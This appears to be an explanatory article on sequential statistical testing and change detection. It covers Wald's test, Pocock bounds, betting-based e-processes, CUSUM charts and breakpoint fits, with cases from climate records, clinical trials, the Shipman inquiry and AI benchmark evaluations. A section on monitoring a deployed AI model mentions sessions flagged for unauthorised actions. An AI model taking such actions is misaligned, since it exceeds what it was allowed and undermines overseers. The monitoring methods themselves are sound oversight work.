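In March 2025, the world still had no official metric for deciding when warming has passed 1.5 °C, as Schonhardt (2025) reported in *Is the 1.5-degree limit toast?*. WMO had convened about ten experts the previous summer to develop one, and their preliminary estimate of current warming was between 1.34 and 1.41 °C. WMO's 2026 forecast still describes the Paris levels as "typically assessed over 20 years", which describes a convention rather than an agreed rule. Betts, a member of the expert group, wants governments to settle the definition before the crossing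 so that they don't spend the years around it arguing over whether it has happened.

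## How can results be tested again and again without raising false alarms?

Climate agencies get another chance to declare that warming has passed 1.5 °C with each new month of temperature data, and AI testers get another chance to declare a threshold crossed whenever they add runs to an evaluation. In the monthly-testing example, a neutral-looking rule had a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten tests. Formal significance tests also become more likely to raise a false alarm when they are repeated as data comes in.

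Suppose a model's true pass rate is exactly 50%, and a tester declares that it differs from 50% if the usual 95% interval excludes 50%. If she looks at the data once, she raises a false alarm 5% of the time. But if she looks after every 20 attempts and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50%, each look adds to the risk. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that five equally spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate to 14.2%, 100 looks to 37.4% and 1,000 looks to 53.0%, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. Ten looks raise it to about 19%. In 1974 McPherson urged medical researchers to fix the number and timing of their looks before a trial, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

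Five independent tests would give a false alarm 23% of the time. The rate is lower here because each look reuses the earlier data, so the errors overlap. But it keeps rising with more looks, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking forever will eventually get a false alarm. The average settles towards 50%, but the interval also narrows, so the average can still fall outside it after any number of looks.

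Stopping at a favourable moment raises the false-alarm rate. If the tester checks the results as often as she likes but always completes 100 attempts and uses only the final interval, her false-alarm rate is still 5%.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test for quality control that allows a look after every single result. The tester picks two pass rates, one clearly below the threshold and one clearly above it. For a threshold of 50%, she might choose 40% and 60%. After each attempt, she divides the probability of the results so far at a rate of 60% by their probability at 40%. With s successes and f failures, this likelihood ratio is

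(0.6/0.4)^s × (0.4/0.6)^f = 1.5^(s − f)

It is easier to add logarithms. Each success adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to a running total, and each failure subtracts the same amount.

She declares the higher rate once the ratio reaches some bar A. To find A, let α be the chance of declaring 60% when the rate is really 40%, and β the chance of the opposite mistake. Every series of results that ends in a declaration of 60% is at least A times as probable at 60% as at 40%. Together, these series have a probability of 1 − β at a rate of 60% and α at a rate of 40%, so 1 − β is at least A × α. Setting

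A = (1 − β)/α

therefore holds the false-alarm rate to roughly α or less. With both error rates at 5%, A is 19 and its logarithm is 2.94. By symmetry, she declares the lower rate when the total falls to −2.94.

Since 2.94/0.405 is 7.3, the test ends when either successes or failures lead by eight. The actual error rate is then 3.8%. A lead of seven would give 5.5%, which is slightly too high.

At a true rate of 60%, the lead grows by an average of 0.2 per attempt. It ends at +8 in 96.2% of tests and at −8 in the other 3.8%. Its average final value is therefore 7.4, so the test takes an average of about 7.4/0.2, or 37, attempts. By symmetry, the average number of attempts is the same at 40%. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs about 65 to achieve 5% error rates. Wald's test is much quicker when the answer is obvious, averaging only about 13 attempts at a true rate of 80%. At 60%,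 however, about one test in eight runs past 65 attempts.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and later in 6 of 10. Failures led by four the first time, and successes led by two the second. Both leads are well short of eight, so under Wald's test the institute would have had to keep testing each time.

If the true rate lies between 40% and 60%, the two error rates no longer apply. At 50%, the lead has no tendency to grow in either direction, so the test takes 64 attempts on average and is equally likely to reach either verdict. About one test in ten takes more than 130 attempts. At 55%, the verdict is "60%" in 83% of tests, after an average of 53 attempts. The tester can choose closer rates, but the test then takes longer. To distinguish 45% from 55%, she needs a lead of 15, which takes about 136 attempts on average if the true rate is either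 of those, and 225 if it is 50%.

She can also cap the number of attempts and report an inconclusive result if she reaches the cap without a verdict. The cap can't add false alarms. With a cap of 100 attempts, about 18% of tests end without a verdict when the true rate is 50%.

### Planned looks

Doctors running a clinical trial can't wait until the end if one treatment is already clearly worse, because patients would keep receiving it. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual solution, which is to repeat significance tests at several interim analyses in a way designed to keep the overall false-alarm rate at its intended level. These group-sequential tests require stronger evidence at each analysis than a single test would, because each extra analysis is another chance for a false alarm.

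Stuart Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look. With ten looks, that level is about 1% instead of 5%. With five, it is about 1.6%, which requires a result of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's version makes it very hard to stop early, but its level at the last look is almost the same as for a single look. The table shows about how many successes a tester needs to declare a pass rate above 50%, if she looks after every 20 attempts and also tests for a rate below 50%.

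| Attempts so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 16 | impossible |
| 40 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| 60 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| 80 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 100 | 60 | 63 | 61 |

The O'Brien–Fleming bar is always about ten successes above half the attempts made so far. It suits a threshold with serious consequences, because early on, only overwhelming evidence triggers a declaration, and a tester who completes all 100 attempts loses very little. Pocock's bar suits a tester who mainly wants to stop early.

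Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to scores for 206 models on a leaderboard of image-and-text benchmarks. One of their stopping rules ends the evaluation as soon as there is enough confidence that a model's score is above or below a set threshold. In the experiment closest to this problem, they dropped models that scored below 60 points and tested the rest until they knew each score to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full set of questions, compared with 50% without the threshold.

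Arviv and colleagues also report an 80% saving when a margin of 2.5 points is acceptable. Much of that saving is due to the size of the leaderboard, which has more questions than such a margin requires, so a smaller sample fixed in advance would also save a lot. The advantage of sequential testing is that nobody has to guess the right sample size beforehand. It saves little in close cases, though. When two models differed by less than 1.2 points, Arviv and colleagues typically needed the whole data set, and a survey, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), also warns that savings depend on how difficult the comparison is. Pocock's method also assumes independent results, roughly normal averages and a number of looks fixed in advance.

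### Betting against the threshold

Newer methods need no schedule and no maximum. They treat the evidence as the balance of an imaginary betting account.

The account starts with 1 unit. The claim under test is that the model has not crossed the threshold, so its pass rate is at most 50%. Before each attempt, the tester stakes part of the account on a success, at even odds. If she stakes 20%, a success multiplies the balance by 1.2 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At a pass rate of exactly 50%, the average multiplier is

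0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

so the game is fair. At any lower rate she loses on average. A large balance is therefore evidence that the pass rate is above 50%.

Ville's inequality implies that, if the claim is true, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 unit and always withdrew the money at 20 would collect more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, and nobody can make an average profit in a fair game. The tester can therefore check after every attempt, for as long as she likes, and declare a crossing when the account reaches 20, while keeping her overall false-alarm risk at or below 5%.

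An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the claim being tested is true, averages at most 1 no matter what rule decides when testing stops. Zhou and colleagues point out that Wald's likelihood ratio is an example. For the claim that the rate is 40%, the ratio grows by half with each success and shrinks by a third with each failure. It reaches 20 when successes outnumber failures by eight, the same lead as before.

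The size of the stake affects how fast the tester reaches a verdict but not the false-alarm guarantee. With a 20% stake, the account takes about 150 attempts on average to reach 20 if the true rate is 60%, and about 30 if it is 80%. With a 60% stake, it takes only about 16 attempts if the true rate is 80%. But if the true rate is 60%, a stake that large makes the account shrink in the long run and usually never reach 20, so the tester misses the crossing. She can change the stake as results come in, provided she sets each one before the attempt it applies to.

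*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tests this guarantee for a threshold of 80%. In 8,000 simulated series of 500 tasks, the agent's true success rate was exactly 80%, so any declaration that it was higher would be false. The highest false-alarm rate among six stake sizes was 4.71%.

Betting accounts also produce intervals. The tester runs a separate account against every possible pass rate and keeps the rates whose accounts have not reached 20. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at the same time with a probability of at least 95%. She can stop whenever the interval is entirely above the threshold, but the interval is wider than an ordinary one. With normal noise, a standard confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary interval at the sample size it is tuned for, and the ratio is larger at other sample sizes.

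### What the 2026 preprints saved

*CELEUS* (2026) describes a way to build such intervals with fewer marked answers. A small language model first estimates whether each of the tested model's answers is correct. The method then tends to select for marking the answers whose estimates look unreliable, and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. On three benchmarks, it reached an interval 5 percentage points wide with 54–62% fewer marked answers than a standard betting method. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it needed 3,242 marked answers instead of 8,144.

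That saving is relative to another sequential method. With a sample size fixed in advance, about 1,540 randomly chosen questions would have given an ordinary interval at least as narrow, so on MMLU being able to stop at any time still doubles the number of questions that need marking. The tested model also has to answer every question in the pool before marking starts, so *CELEUS* saves only on marking. The guarantee assumes that the model stays fixed and that the questions are a random sample of the wider population. In a simulation, the intervals of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because it used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

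In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used older models' past results to choose informative questions for a new model, but found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better.

For comparisons between models, *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) reports savings of 79.5% and 54.7% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. Each test checked whether the larger of two related models was better in at least one of ten groups of questions. This is a modest claim, and the larger model in the first comparison had about ten times as many parameters as the smaller one. The method is exact only for a fixed set of questions in random order.

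*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that normally stops testing once a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials, most with 200 questions asked ten times each, it cut the number of attempts by 57–97% and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. When a model almost never succeeds, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues long enough to catch a rare success, which matters for dangerous capabilities.

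Pilditch defends early stopping with the Bayesian argument that, given the data and prior beliefs, the reason for stopping should not affect what the tester believes. Even if this is right, it doesn't establish how often her intervals will contain the true value. In his simulation, intervals meant to contain it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Interval width is also a poor target when the question is whether a threshold has been crossed. For a 50% threshold, an interval from 65% to 90% is enough to decide despite being wide, while a narrow one from 49% to 54% is not.

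### AusClinBench: a pass line that moved

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Of his 142 questions, 137 count towards the main score. Before he ran any model, he wrote down a rule based on the leading model's 95% interval. Models failed if the whole interval lay below 90% and passed if it all lay above 90%. Otherwise, he had to add questions. This was a good start because the rule used the interval instead of the bare score and allowed for an undecided result.

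The verdict in July 2026 was that models failed, because even the best of the first ten had an interval entirely below the 90% pass line. Newer models did better. After seeing their results, Epstein raised the pass line to 95% on 7 September, arguing that one wrong answer in ten is too many when a decision about a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine depends on the answer.

GPT-6 Astra Pro, the leader in the October edition, answered 127 of the 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval includes both 90% and 95%, so the verdict is undecided with either threshold. Epstein concludes that moving the threshold did not produce the result.

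That is true so far, but the line will matter once he adds questions. He estimates that if the leader kept scoring 92.7%, its whole interval would fall below 95% after about 350 questions, and models would fail. By the same formula, the interval would be wholly above the original 90% after about 475 questions, and models would pass. The verdict would therefore depend on a choice he made after seeing results. He also discloses that a "models fail" verdict would keep his project going and that the higher line made this verdict easier to reach. The clinical argument for 95% may well be sound, but a line revised after the results should apply only to data collected afterwards.

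Adding questions until the interval excludes the threshold also means checking the results repeatedly. The rule has no preset maximum number of questions, as Epstein acknowledges, so the error rate grows with every check. If a model's true score were exactly at the 95% threshold, he would eventually declare a pass or fail by chance.

The leader's score is also the highest of 28 noisy scores, which tends to bias it upward. That bias is likely to be small here because only one other model, GPT-6 Astra at 92.0%, scored close to the leader.

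Fixing the model and the line now, then testing that model on new questions with a sequential rule, would remedy all three problems. Wald's test of 90% against 95% would do. Each correct answer adds 0.054 to the total and each wrong one subtracts 0.693, so one mistake cancels about thirteen correct answers. The existing 127 correct and 10 wrong answers add up to −0.06, so they fit the two rates almost equally well. If the true score is near 93%, the test would need about 250 new questions on average to reach a verdict, and it could favor either rate.

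### A biased test stays biased

Sequential methods control the error that comes from observing only some of the possible results, but they don't correct an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 40%, but the grader accepts a third of its failed attempts. The recorded rate is then 60%, and Wald's test signals a crossing 96% of the time, after 37 attempts on average.

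The answer key for *AusClinBench* contained an error of this kind. Epstein had used a 2017 review to answer a question about preventing further attacks of rheumatic fever, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. He had marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. Correcting this key raised the leading model's score from 126 correct answers to 127, and the estimated number of questions needed for a verdict from about 205 to about 350. If two of those 127 answers had been marked correct because of wrong keys, the model's interval would fall entirely below 95% and the verdict would become a fail. One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and nobody has independently reviewed them.

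A guarantee for a fixed set of questions also covers only the score on that set, not how the model would do on other questions.

The quantity usually has to stay fixed too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. It estimates the chance that an AI system's next session will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. This chance can only fall during testing, because each new kind of failure joins the list of known ones. The paper's method gives an upper bound on the chance that remains valid every time testers check the results, so a developer can stop testing once the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The basic version assumes that the test sessions resemble real use.

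Most capabilities and rates of progress can rise or fall. In another experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an agent's account reached the level required for a declaration at the 14th task. The researchers then fed in 340 failures in a row, which left the account practically empty. The early results were good evidence of high reliability at the time, but a tester who relied on a declaration based on them would miss the later collapse. To catch it, the tester needs a method designed to detect change, such as CUSUM.

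## How can a change be detected soon after it happens?

Wald's test assumes that a model's true pass rate stays constant. In change detection, the rate starts on the safe side of a threshold and may cross it at an unknown time. The tester wants an alarm soon after the crossing and as few false alarms as possible before it.

The tester has to decide how much weight to give old readings. A hundred days with no sign of a change show that nothing has changed so far, but if they count in full against a change tomorrow, the alarm will come far too late. If she looks only at today's reading, she loses the benefit of combining readings.

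### Three charts by hand

Suppose a company tests a deployed model every day. The model's underlying score is 40, and the daily measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of 4 points. After day 4, a scaffold upgrade raises the underlying score to 44 without the testers' knowledge.

The engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the simplest chart in the 1920s to monitor factory production. It compares only the latest reading with a limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal level, so the upper limit here is 52.

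The second chart uses the exponentially weighted average and gives each new reading a weight λ of 0.2. While nothing changes, the standard deviation of this average settles at

σ √( λ/(2 − λ) )

or 1.33 points. A limit 2.96 of these above the normal level is about 43.9.

The statistician E. S. Page published the third chart, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. It starts at zero and follows the rule

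S = max(0, previous S + reading − target − k)

with an alarm when S reaches h. The target is the normal level, 40. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the tester wants to detect, so she sets it to 2 points to catch a rise of 4. A common choice for h is five standard deviations, or 20 points. Each day she therefore adds the reading minus 42, and if the result is negative, she writes down zero.

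| Day | Reading | Weighted average | Reading − 42 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 40.6 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 37 | 39.9 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 40.1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 39.7 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 46 | 40.9 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 44 | 41.6 | +2 | 6 |
| 7 | 41 | 41.4 | −1 | 5 |
| 8 | 49 | 43.0 | +7 | 12 |
| 9 | 47 | 43.8 | +5 | 17 |
| 10 | 48 | 44.6 | +6 | 23 |

The weighted average and the CUSUM both raise an alarm on day 10, six readings after the change. The Shewhart chart raises none, because no single reading comes near 52.

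The CUSUM needs its floor at zero to detect a change quickly. Without the floor, the sum would have been −9 after day 4 and only 14 on day 10. After 100 quiet days it would be around −200. A rise of 4 points would then add 2 points a day to the sum on average, so the sum would take another 100 days to get back to zero. With the floor, the CUSUM is in effect a series of Wald tests, with a new test starting whenever the sum falls to zero.

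### How long each chart takes

The average run length is the average number of readings until a chart raises an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* compares the standard Shewhart and CUSUM charts. It gives 465 readings between false alarms for the CUSUM, as does the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The table adds the weighted average with the settings used above.

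| Shift in the underlying value | Shewhart, limits at 3σ | Weighted average, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5σ, h = 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 42 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The weighted average does about as well as the CUSUM. The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker only for very large shifts, when one reading is usually enough.

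These figures are for charts that watch for changes in both directions. A tester who cares only about a rise can drop the lower half, which doubles the time between false alarms to about 740 readings for the Shewhart chart and 930 for the CUSUM.

The Shewhart chart averages 370 readings before a false alarm, but it has a 24% chance of giving one within the first 100. In simulations by SigmaXL, a statistics software company, a chart with an average of 370 had a median of only 255. The company's figures also show that if the CUSUM starts partway to its alarm limit instead of at zero, it detects a one-sigma shift present from the start in an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. This head start makes sense just after a repair, when the tester most wants to know whether the fault is still there.

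### What is optimal about CUSUM

In 1971 Gary Lorden compared all rules that average at least some chosen number of readings, γ, before a false alarm. He judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, when the timing of the change and the readings before it make that delay longest. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that happens when the sum is at zero. Lorden proved that, as γ grows, the ratio between CUSUM's worst-case delay and the shortest possible one approaches 1. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the field, Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is exactly the shortest possible for every γ.

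The same theory shows that making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of γ. Raising h from four standard deviations to five increases the average time between false alarms from 168 readings to 465, but it increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only from 8.4 readings to 10.4.

Both proofs assume that the readings are independent, that the tester knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the shift is sudden and lasting. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 4 points is not optimal for one of 2 points or for a slow drift. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic, because it assumes the worst possible readings before the change.

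The assumption that errors are independent is often the weakest. In 1998 T. L. Lai extended Lorden's result to many kinds of dependent data, but the tester has to design the chart to account for the dependence. If errors in consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.5 and the tester ignores it, a one-sided CUSUM that would otherwise average about 930 readings between false alarms averages only a few dozen.

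For passes and failures, the CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, as Wald's test does. Lorden showed that an alarm level of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. If an agent normally succeeds in 90% of its tasks and the tester wants to catch a fall to 70%, each failure adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, and each success subtracts 0.25. With an alarm level of ln 1,000, or 6.9, seven failures in a row are always enough to set off the alarm, however long the agent had been succeeding. The agent in the earlier experiment, which failed 340 times in a row, would have set it off by the seventh failure.

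### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Two British scandals led statisticians to ask how early such methods could have detected excess deaths. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP), murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a form of Wald's test to the old records. The test compares actual deaths with the number expected for patients of that kind. If it is tuned to detect a doubled death rate, each period adds

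O × ln 2 − E

where O is the number of deaths and E the expected number. With ten expected deaths, 15 actual ones add 0.4 and 20 add 3.9.

With limits the researchers considered reasonable, the alarm for Bristol could have come after the 1991 national register of heart surgery appeared. The records they studied ran to 1995. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and the death rate used for comparison. The researchers also tested the results of a team of London heart surgeons and found no significant deviation.

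Detection in 1985 would have come before most of Shipman's killings. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a woman he killed in January 1986 as the 65th of his 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Detection in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest. The choice of data and baseline moved the date by twelve years, far more than any difference between the charts in the table. Spiegelhalter and Best call Shipman only theoretically detectable in 1985, because the analysts knew whom to look for and nobody was collecting GPs' death rates at the time.

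### Watching thousands of doctors

A regulator looking for another Shipman would have to monitor every GP in England and Wales. There were about 27,000, so even if each chart rarely gave a false alarm, the charts together would give many.

A pilot study tested this on 1,009 GPs using data from 1993 to 1999. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 of them, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold of 3. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. *Following Shipman*, the study's own report, gives 33 alarms with a different threshold, chosen to catch 97% of doctors with a large rise in deaths. If the pilot was typical, monitoring all GPs would have produced about 320 alarms with the first threshold and 880 with the second.

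An alarm level of 3 is nearly the natural logarithm of 20, and the fixed-rate test led to a declaration when its betting account reached 20. In that test, this level kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. A CUSUM keeps restarting from zero, so the same level guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 readings apart on average.

England's health regulator later monitored hospitals in the same way. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes around 1,200 groups of patients in each of 160 hospital trusts, potentially requiring about 200,000 CUSUMs. If each chart averaged 930 readings between false alarms, that many charts would give about 215 false alarms every time new data arrived. The regulator therefore needed much stricter limits, and its system raised about 30 alerts a quarter.

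With so many charts, some false alarms are unavoidable, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues prefer to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. They found that the limits that kept this rate below 10% shifted as new data came in. This was hard to explain to the public, so the regulator chose a fixed limit close to the one the method usually gave. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could have caused one in five alerts from a related system at Imperial College London.

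An alert starts an inquiry into the cause. The regulator checked the 85 alerts raised between August 2007 and July 2008 for errors in the records and unusual mixes of patients, then pursued 42 of them with the hospitals. At Mid Staffordshire, the worst case in the regulator's data, the chart for stroke deaths passed the alert level of 3 in the third quarter of 2007 and the alarm level of 5 two quarters later. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records, but an investigation that began in March 2008 found that too many patients really had been dying.

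### Monitoring a deployed AI model

Change detection suits a deployed model because the readings are frequent and come from one system with a fairly stable baseline. Suppose an automatic monitor normally flags one session in 1,000 for unauthorised actions, and the company wants to know if that rate doubles. A CUSUM updated daily with an alarm level of ln 1,000 will average at least 1,000 days between false alarms if the counts follow the assumed distribution.

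How soon the sum reaches the alarm level of 6.9 depends on how often sessions are flagged. Once the rate has doubled, the sum rises by about 0.39 for every flag expected at the old rate, so it reaches 6.9 after about 18 such expected flags. That takes about two days with 10,000 sessions a day and about six months with 100. Detecting a rare but serious behaviour quickly therefore requires either very heavy use or a lower alarm level, which causes more false alarms.

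If a new customer gives the model unusually risky work, the share of flagged sessions will rise even though the model behaves as before. The company can adjust the expected number of flags for the kind of work, as the hospital charts adjust for the kind of patient, but it still has to investigate each alarm. One user may also produce dozens of related flags in an afternoon, so the counts may not be independent.

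*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method that doesn't require a known distribution or independent readings. In one version, the tester opens a new betting account with 1 unit before every reading, keeps betting with all the old ones, and adds up the balances. While nothing has changed, no account makes a profit on average, so the expected total is never more than the number of readings so far. If she raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000, a false alarm will therefore take at least 1,000 readings on average. After a change, the accounts opened around that time grow quickly, whatever happened to the older ones.

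Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They wanted to detect when the team went from losing by an average of at least one point a game to winning by an average of more than one. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and they required an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The method raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after star player LeBron James returned to the team.

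Zhou and colleagues have applied this approach to AI evaluation, in audits that look for groups of questions on which a model does badly. The auditor chooses each new question based on earlier answers, and may search for some time before finding a weakness. Some of the tests therefore include change detection, to allow for useful evidence that begins partway through the audit. This differs from monitoring a deployed model for changes in behaviour, because the model stays the same throughout the audit.

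### Successive models

Control charts work much less well for tracking capability across successive models. A CUSUM that needs ten readings to detect a shift takes ten days with daily tests, but 20 months if a company releases a model every two months. By then, the decision the alarm was meant to inform has usually been made.

The baseline is also rising. In the monthly-testing example, the underlying score starts at 40 and rises by 1 point a month. If a tester keeps the target at 40, with k at 2 and h at 20, the CUSUM will raise an alarm in month 8 even without noise, when the score is 48. The alarm shows that the score is no longer 40, which was already known, but not that it has reached 50.

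To fix this, the tester can forecast each score from the earlier trend and chart the difference between the actual score and the forecast. While the trend continues, the differences scatter around zero. If the pace doubles to 2 points a month, the differences grow by 1 point a month, and without noise the same CUSUM raises an alarm after eight months.

But any error in the forecast trend also builds up. If the score had been rising by 1.2 points a month all along, the differences would grow by 0.2 points a month and the chart would raise an alarm after about two years, even though progress had never accelerated. The fewer models the tester has for estimating the earlier trend, the larger this error is likely to be.

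A poor baseline can be damaging, as it was when the government set hospital targets for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trust in Somerset that had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second year, when the low count was probably luck. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target three years in a row. The researchers recommend estimating a baseline from several periods, or adjusting a single unusual one towards the average.

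## How can one tell that a trend has become faster?

A control chart of forecast errors treats the earlier trend as known. A two-piece linear fit estimates the earlier and the later trend from the same data. If t is the month and c is the breakpoint, the date at which the fit allows the slope to change, the fitted score is

a + b·t up to month c

a + b·t + d·(t − c) after month c

The two lines meet at the breakpoint c, where the slope changes from b to b + d. A least-squares program finds the values of a, b and d that bring the lines closest to the readings. If d is clearly above zero, the rise has become faster. The slope ratio, (b + d)/b, is the factor by which it sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's AECI scores.

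### How long a doubling can stay hidden

Suppose that the score in the monthly-testing example rises by 1 point a month for a while and then by 2. Single readings still scatter with a standard deviation σ of 4 points. The slope of a line through n monthly readings has a standard error of

σ √( 12 / ( n(n² − 1) ) )

With twelve readings on each side of the change, each slope has a standard error of 0.33 points a month. The difference between the two slopes has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.47. The doubling adds 1 point a month to the slope, which is about 2.1 standard errors. With eight readings on each side, it is only about 1.1. The table shows how often a tester who knows when the change happened would detect it with an ordinary 5% test.

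| Readings on each side | Standard error of the difference (points a month) | Doubling, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.35 | 0.7 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 15 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 24 | 0.17 | 6.0 | nearly 100% |

With a year of data from before the pace doubled and a year from after, she would still miss the change 44% of the time. A company that releases a model every two months would need two and a half years to collect fifteen readings after a change.

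Having more readings from before a change reduces the number needed afterward to detect it. With 24 readings before the change, about ten after it give an 80% chance of detection. If the earlier trend line were known exactly, seven readings after the change would work as well as fifteen before and fifteen after.

It is also easier to detect that the slope has changed than to show that it has doubled, so testing for a rate threshold of "twice the earlier pace" takes far more data than testing for any acceleration. With twelve readings on each side and estimated slopes of exactly 1 and 2, the 95% interval for the slope ratio runs from about 1.05 to 6. The interval is lopsided because the earlier slope is the denominator, and a value as low as a third of a point a month is consistent with the data. Even if the pace had tripled, the later slope would on average be only 1.3 standard errors above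 twice the earlier one.

### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

The table assumes that the tester fixed the breakpoint in advance. People more often plot the scores, notice a bend and test for a change there. Noise also produces bends, and a test at the most striking of many possible dates will often give a significant result even if the trend did not change.

A test published by the economist Gregory Chow in 1960 compares the fits before and after a date chosen beforehand. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how to correct the test when the analyst searches for the date instead. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every admissible date, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest value that chance alone would produce over the same search.

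Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, measured how much searching for the breakpoint raises the significance threshold for 54 years of temperature data. They simulated 100,000 series with a constant slope and searched each for its best breakpoint, excluding the first and last tenth of the years. A difference in slopes is significant at about 2.0 standard errors if the date is fixed in advance, but it has to reach 3.1 if the date is found by searching. At a fixed date, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the monthly tester faced a similar threshold, she would need about 18 readings on each side, instead of 14 or 15, for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

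She can avoid this penalty if she has a reason other than the scores to test a particular date, such as a company starting to use a new training method on that date. But she has to name the date before she sees the scores that follow it.

### Correlated errors and series of records

Autocorrelated errors can look like changes of slope. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference with twelve readings on each side is about 1.5 times the value in the table. The doubling then amounts to 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.1. A tester who ignores the correlation will find a "significant" change about 20% of the time even when the slope is constant.

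Beaulieu and colleagues found additional breaks around 2000 and 2012 in HadCRUT, a British temperature record, when they assumed independent errors and let the lines jump at each breakpoint. The later break looked like a surge in warming. Both breaks disappeared once they allowed for autocorrelation.

A record-only series, which keeps only the models that beat every earlier one, also distorts the fit. It is suitable for tracking what the best available model can do, but records, like the best of many runs, are biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of models. Suppose an industry goes from testing one model a month to testing four, all with the same underlying score, and the analyst keeps only the best result. The best of four noisy readings is on average 4.1 points too high. If the number of models grows gradually over a year, this bias adds about a third of a point a month to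 a true slope of 1, so the fit shows an acceleration that never happened. Leaving out the models that fell short also removes much of the visible scatter, so the standard error comes out too small.

### Has global warming accelerated?

Climate scientists using the same two-piece fit have reached opposite conclusions about whether warming has sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted connected and unconnected lines to four yearly temperature records ending in 2023. In every fit, the last change of slope came between 1963 and 1973.

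In the HadCRUT temperature record, the most likely later breakpoint was 2012. Warming ran at 0.19 °C per decade before it and 0.29 °C per decade after it, about 1.5 times as fast. But the difference was only 1.5 standard errors, well short of the 3.1 needed for significance. Reaching that threshold would have required a later rate of 0.39 °C per decade, more than double the earlier one. If the date had been fixed in advance from other evidence, an increase of about 70% would have been enough.

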